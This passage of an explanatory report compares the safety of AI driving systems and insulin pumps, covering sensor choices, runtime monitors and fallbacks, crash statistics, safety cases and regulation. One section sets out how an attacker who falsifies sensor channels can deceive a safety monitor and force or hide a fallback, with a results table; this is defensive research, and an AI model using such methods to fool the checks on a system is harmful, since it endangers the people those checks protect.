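Tesla cites this problem of combining channels as a reason to use cameras alone. Teslarati quotes the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, on what he calls sensor contention: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He says that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla's safety improved once it focused on cameras. New India Abroad reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in January 2026 that cameras already capture enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it.

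Cameras also cost less than lidar, which matters to a company that wants to build millions of robotaxis, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, replies that a car with "weak sensing" reaches a safety ceiling long before it becomes much better than a human driver, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. On this view, lidar and radar supply information that better software can't recover from a poor image. Cost is also less of an obstacle than it was. Waymo (2026) says the streamlined design of its sixth-generation system, which still uses cameras, lidar and radar, lowers costs.

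Elluswamy may be right about most scenes, but if low sun has turned the part of an image containing a pedestrian completely white, no network can find the pedestrian from that image alone. Earlier frames might help for a moment. Musk is right that disagreement between sensors forces a choice, and a bad rule for making it could cause the car to brake for phantom obstacles. Removing the lidar removes the disagreement, but the camera can still be wrong, and the car loses a sign that something is wrong.

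The low-visibility crashes that NHTSA is investigating illustrate this loss. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed its software for detecting degraded camera images when the company began to drop radar in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software failed to detect the degraded images or warned too late. A monitor that depends on the camera can fail for the same reason as the network it monitors.

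Musk also said that Waymo's cars can't drive on highways because of sensor contention. But Waymo carried passengers on freeways until it suspended those trips in November 2026, and its recalls over closed lanes describe faults in recognition and priorities, not disagreement between sensors.

The case for several sensor types seems stronger on dependability, because they are less likely to fail together. Nobody has shown how large the benefit is on real roads. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports about one million unsupervised miles for Tesla's robotaxis, against 200 million for Waymo. Even with equal mileage, comparing the two companies would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because their software, maps and service areas also differ.

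### When the monitor gets false data

An attacker could deceive the monitor as well as the neural network. Al-Eryani studied this for mobile phone networks, where a learned controller distributes traffic among transmitters and a monitor can switch to a verified fallback. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, some of which an attacker could own.

Suppose three glucose sensors read 60, 60 and 170 mg/dL. If at most one is false, the true value is 60. With only two sensors, reading 60 and 170, nobody can tell which is false. In general, if an attacker controls q channels, the monitor must be able to work out the state after losing any 2q channels. The number doubles because the attacker could otherwise make the readings fit a second explanation, in which the attacked channels are correct and q others are false.

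Al-Eryani proved that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that doesn't override the learned controller until the system nears danger. The proof assumes a linear model of the network and an immediate switch. If the condition fails, the attacker can make a safe state and a dangerous state produce identical readings, and more computing power won't help tell them apart. Random sensor errors are easier to handle because engineers can estimate how often they occur.

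He then ran one attack against several monitors in a model with six transmitters. A load deviation above 1 counts as unsafe.

| Monitor | Fallback took over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the state the attacker prefers | Never | 52.9 |
| Fits one best estimate to all readings | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switches whenever the readings are ambiguous | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Switches if any state that fits the readings is near danger | Step 13 | 0.58 |

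The last monitor is the best compromise in theory. It can't miss a dangerous state, provided the true state is among those it checks, and it interrupts the network less than the monitor that switches to the fallback at any ambiguity. But an attacker can still trigger the fallback at will, so the attack makes the system less available rather than less safe.

Trusted measurements help a great deal. In the same model, adding a third counter inside the base station, where phones can't falsify it, let the monitor tolerate false data on all six channels that came from phones, up from two false channels without it.

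These figures don't apply to cars or insulin pumps, but the basic argument does. Most insulin systems have one glucose sensor, so if an attacker controls it, the monitor has no independent glucose reading. A finger-prick test could serve as a trusted measurement, though only a few times a day. The pump could also allow for false readings. If a reading of 170 might be 60 too high, the earlier formula would permit 0.8 units instead of 2, assuming no insulin is already active. The patient would then get too little insulin whenever the reading was correct, and the allowance would not cover a larger falsification.

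### Handing over to a person

Many systems use a person as the fallback. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 54 metres in that time and needs another 33 to brake, for a total of about 87 metres, twice as far as the automatic fallback needs. Some drivers take much longer. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

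Some cars no longer offer this option. Tesla's Cybercab, which the company has begun selling to selected customers, has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026).

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, but they cannot respond quickly enough to prevent a collision. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A question and its answer therefore take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 to 10 metres. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene.

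Waymo's remote assistants advise the car but do not steer it, and the car can reject their advice. Some US staff could move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The advice can be wrong. In Austin, an assistant wrongly told a car that a loading school bus had no active signals.

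Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. That may be plenty if cars ask for help at unrelated times. But if one event made 5% of the fleet ask at once, each assistant would have about two cars to help. A similar surge happened in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked for confirmation first. The company said the surge of requests caused delays and added to the congestion.

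Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American companies about remote assistance in February 2026, argues that cars without a safety driver need much stricter safeguards than cars with one.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car that gets no useful answer usually stops. This works well in a laboratory corridor, but sudden braking on a road can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The second car travels 30 metres before it begins to brake, so it will hit the first even if its brakes are just as good. A false alarm from the monitor can therefore injure someone even when the road ahead is clear. The stopped car may also block a freeway lane, a railway crossing or an ambulance.

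Pulling over is often safer, but it requires the car to detect its surroundings correctly. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over as a fallback and dragged her about 6 metres, injuring her further.

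Stopping an insulin pump is safe only for a limited time. Pumps deliver fast-acting insulin, so the body's supply runs out within hours, and acids can then build up to dangerous levels. So automated systems generally return to a preprogrammed background rate when the sensor signal disappears. This fallback needs no glucose reading, so a faulty sensor can't corrupt it. But it keeps delivering insulin even if the person's glucose is already falling, unless they notice and stop it.

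## What evidence is asked for before such a system is used?

Fallbacks can fail too, so somebody has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. One obvious form of evidence is a long record of driving without serious harm, though fatal crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous number of miles to learn much about them.

### How many miles are enough?

If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a developer has to drive without a death until that chance falls to 5%:

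n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

The death rate on American roads is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At a rate of 1.1, the developer needs about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to 4.74/r, where r is the death rate per mile, or about 430 million miles.

In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman says Waymo needs a billion miles of driving to show whether its cars reduce traffic deaths. A simple calculation supports his figure. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, so a car with half their death rate would cause five or six. To show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers, the car would have to cause five or fewer, and it would have only about a 53% chance of doing so.

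Software updates weaken the evidence further. If only the last 30 million miles were driven on the current release, with no deaths, those miles rule out only death rates above 10 per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate. Most of the software carries over from one release to the next, so the older miles are still relevant, but there is no agreed way to weight them. The release that worsened how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses shows that an update can break something that used to work.

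### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash counts, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
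|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human crash rate as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo builds that benchmark from police records and traffic counts, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

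The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

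In both studies, Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for human drivers, but the benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. More of it probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the wider urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets it serves. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% under one benchmark and 76% under the other, so a precise percentage means little unless the benchmark is given with it.

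Fifty million miles were also too few to answer some questions. Teoh and colleagues counted one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, so their interval for cyclists runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to 269% more. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

Injury figures for robotaxis are hard to compare with those for human drivers because a robotaxi between trips has nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared reported crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human crashes. When the driverless car had people inside, someone was injured in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo gives a fairly good answer to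 this kind of criticism, saying that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes.

Choosing which human drivers to compare the cars with is harder. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in older cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), addressed the difference in car age. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts an "Average" standard with a "Professional" one, under which a driver should slow down before a child runs out.

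This evidence is of little use for judging other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. The comparison is also limited to surface streets, so it doesn't cover the closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's November recall. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) prepared human benchmarks for freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, but Waymo still had too few freeway miles to use them.

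### A good average and a repeated failure

A fleet of cars can have a low crash rate even if the cars keep making the same dangerous mistake. Suppose a fleet meets a loading school bus once every 20,000 miles, illegally passes 1% of these buses, and injures a child in one of every 10,000 illegal passes. Over 271 million miles, the cars would illegally pass about 136 buses, with a little more than a 1% chance of injuring any child. The injury statistics would almost certainly look the same as if the cars had stopped every time.

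Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, so a good average safety record is not a defence. He compares 24 school-bus violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin with some 7,000 by the area's human drivers, and estimates that these represent roughly 12% of the robotaxis and 1% of the drivers. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road most of the day and meets many more buses than a private car. A fair comparison would count violations per bus encountered, but nobody has published that figure.

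His criterion still seems right for situations that a developer can name in advance. If the cars fail in one of them, the developer can exclude it from the operational design domain, as Koopman wanted Waymo to do with loading school buses. The criterion is less useful for situations nobody has thought of, where the average is the public's only protection.

### Simulated streets

Simulation lets developers test rare situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. In the simplest kind, engineers replay a recorded drive with new software. But if the new software brakes earlier than the old did, a pedestrian in the recording still moves exactly as before. In a closed-loop simulation, the other road users react, so engineers can see what a mistake would lead to.

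In scenario testing, engineers describe a situation, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary the walking speed, the gap and the light across these runs. Suppose the situation arises once every 100,000 miles and the car avoids a collision in all of 1,000 runs. By the same rule as before, its chance of a collision in that situation is below 3/1,000 with 95% confidence, which means fewer than 3 such collisions per 100 million miles. Encountering the situation 1,000 times on the road would take 100 million miles of driving.

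Simulation also allows a stricter benchmark than crash statistics. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

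These results hold only if the 1,000 simulated runs vary as real encounters do and the simulated images cause the same errors as real ones. A simulator that doesn't model low sun, for example, can't reproduce the low-sun crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. Developers can check the simulator by recreating real drives and comparing the results, but they have few real drives of rare situations to compare against.

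### Arguing that a car is safe

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For example, the starting claim might be that a car fails to yield to a pedestrian at most once in 100 million miles on streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, by day and at dusk.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
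|---|---|---|
| The car has to yield to a pedestrian once every 10 miles | Records of drives on the streets it will serve | A market street has far more pedestrians |
| The camera network misses 1 in 100,000 until it is too late to brake | Tests on labelled recordings, covering each pair of conditions | The recordings contain almost no handcarts |
| The lidar check misses 1 in 100 of the people the camera network misses | Tests of both on the same scenes | People labelled the lidar data from the camera images |
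| If either detects the person, the car stops in time | Simulation, and braking tests on wet and dry tracks | The simulator overestimates the tyres' grip |

The argument multiplies three claims. The car encounters a person once every 10 miles, the camera network misses 1 person in 100,000, and lidar misses at most 1 in 100 of those, which together give one failure in 100 million miles. The third claim is the hardest to support. To show it, engineers need about 300 people whom the camera network missed and lidar detected every time. Collecting those 300 camera misses on the road would take 30 million encounters, or 300 million miles, the same distance needed to test the whole claim directly. Breaking up the claim therefore saves miles only if the engineers can produce realistic camera misses in some other way, for example by staging scenes with dummies in bad light. Zheng and colleagues make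 the related point that a strong benchmark score for one model doesn't establish that the integrated system behaves correctly.

Safety cases can also be written as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A reviewer should try to refute the argument, and the developer should revise it when events contradict it. Koopman believes the school bus incidents invalidated Waymo's safety argument, because two attempted fixes had passed the company's own validation and then failed on the road.

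### Five standards for vehicles

Engineers rely on published standards to decide what such an argument has to include.

| Standard | Subject | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | Faults in electronics and software | Grade each hazard by severity, exposure and how well a driver could control it, then apply stricter methods to higher grades |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun | Find the conditions that trigger them, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
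| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Set safety requirements for the network and its data, argue that it meets them, and monitor it in use |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | The whole autonomous product | Write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and track whether its claims hold in use |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Deliberate attacks | Analyse threats, rate the damage and feasibility of each attack, and handle new weaknesses until the vehicle is scrapped |

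The missing handcarts fall under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 alone would not cover them properly, because the computer ran the network exactly as designed. For the highest grade of hazard, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. None of the five sets a comparable figure for how many pedestrians a network may miss, so the developer has to choose one and justify it.

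### What health regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices before sale, and the evidence it requires depends on the device's risk. "Clearance" normally means that the maker has shown its device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo route, as Apple's irregular-rhythm alert did in 2018. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective in their own right. The MiniMed 670G insulin system received this approval in 2016.

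The evidence required also depends on the maker's stated purpose. A watch that warns of possible hypertension is a medical device, but a general wellness product may need no review. In January 2026 the FDA extended that exemption to some wearables that estimate blood pressure, provided their makers offer the estimate for wellness only, though wearers might well take it as seriously as a reading from a medical device.

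The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers the whole life cycle of a device. It recommends that makers describe the training and test data, keep the two separate, report results for relevant patient groups, and plan how to detect a decline in performance. For infusion pumps, which include insulin pumps, the FDA has recommended a safety case since 2014.

Networks improve with new data, but a significant change to a cleared device normally needs another review. In 2022, Congress gave makers a way to avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, the tests each change must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. For example, a plan for a hypertension alert might permit retraining if specificity stays above 92% on a fixed group of people whose data was not used in training. If the new version passes, the maker can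 release it without another review. American robotaxi companies do not need this kind of federal agreement to update their driving software.

Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to give the FDA a list of each device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The 2025 draft also covers threats specific to AI, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a network.

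Many devices have reached the market with little clinical evidence. In 2024 Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. In 2025 Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's summaries for 903 devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a study of clinical performance, and 24% stated that none had been done. Most of these devices analyse hospital scans, so the shares may differ for wearables. Apple tested its hypertension alert on more than 2,000 people, but that study measured the alerts' accuracy, and nobody has yet shown that people who get them have fewer strokes.

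### The law on driverless cars in December 2026

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection, but none tests how well an automated system drives in traffic. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry the same day into the data behind that certification and how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. States can add their own conditions. California requires a permit, which allowed it to bar Waymo from its freeways in November. Axios reported in July that federal legislation was stalled.

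A United Nations body adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a safety case, a data recorder and monitoring in service. The rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. That makes sense for networks, since a developer could train one to pass any fixed test, but it gives the safety case's auditors a great deal of responsibility.

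In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), a UN official says the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom have endorsed the global rules for driverless vehicles. Endorsement doesn't make the rules national law. There are two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, and one for countries such as the United States, which must consider adopting it but may decide not to. China is preparing its own mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

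The European Union already requires vehicles to be approved before sale, and has had specific rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first for small production runs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 comes close to Koopman's criterion, because its safety principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to implement the Act fully in 2027.

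### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to cars and medical devices in different ways. As passed in 2024, it applies directly to a medical device if the AI is the device or a safety component of it, and if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. European rules require that assessment for most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment. The maker must then meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Where appropriate, the system must also resist attacks such as adversarial examples and data poisoning, both of which the Act names.

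Those duties apply to cars only indirectly. The Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so carmakers will face them only as part of vehicle approval. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way, after complaints that manufacturers would have to meet two overlapping sets of requirements.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, a European insulin system with a deep network has to satisfy the ordinary medical device rules, which already cover safety, clinical evidence and software security.

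### Approval first, or recall later?

In the United States, a watchmaker needs the FDA's permission before its watch may warn people of hypertension, but a company needs no federal permission to put new driving software on a public road.

Relying on recalls has some advantages for cars. Makers can install a repair in days and release improvements without a long review. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm over time than waiting for much safer ones. But until a fault is discovered, people on the street bear a risk they did not agree to. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault, which is much harder with a watch than with a car, and this is a good reason to require more evidence in advance for health devices.

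Approved devices may still need to be recalled, as Abbott's faulty glucose sensors showed, because a regulator examines a sample of evidence before sale and can't foresee every production fault or change in use. For cars, the most useful addition would probably be a modest one that IIHS wants from NHTSA, a requirement that every company disclose its mileage. Waymo supports better reporting. With the mileage figures, researchers could at least tell whether the other fleets crash more or less often than the human drivers they replace.
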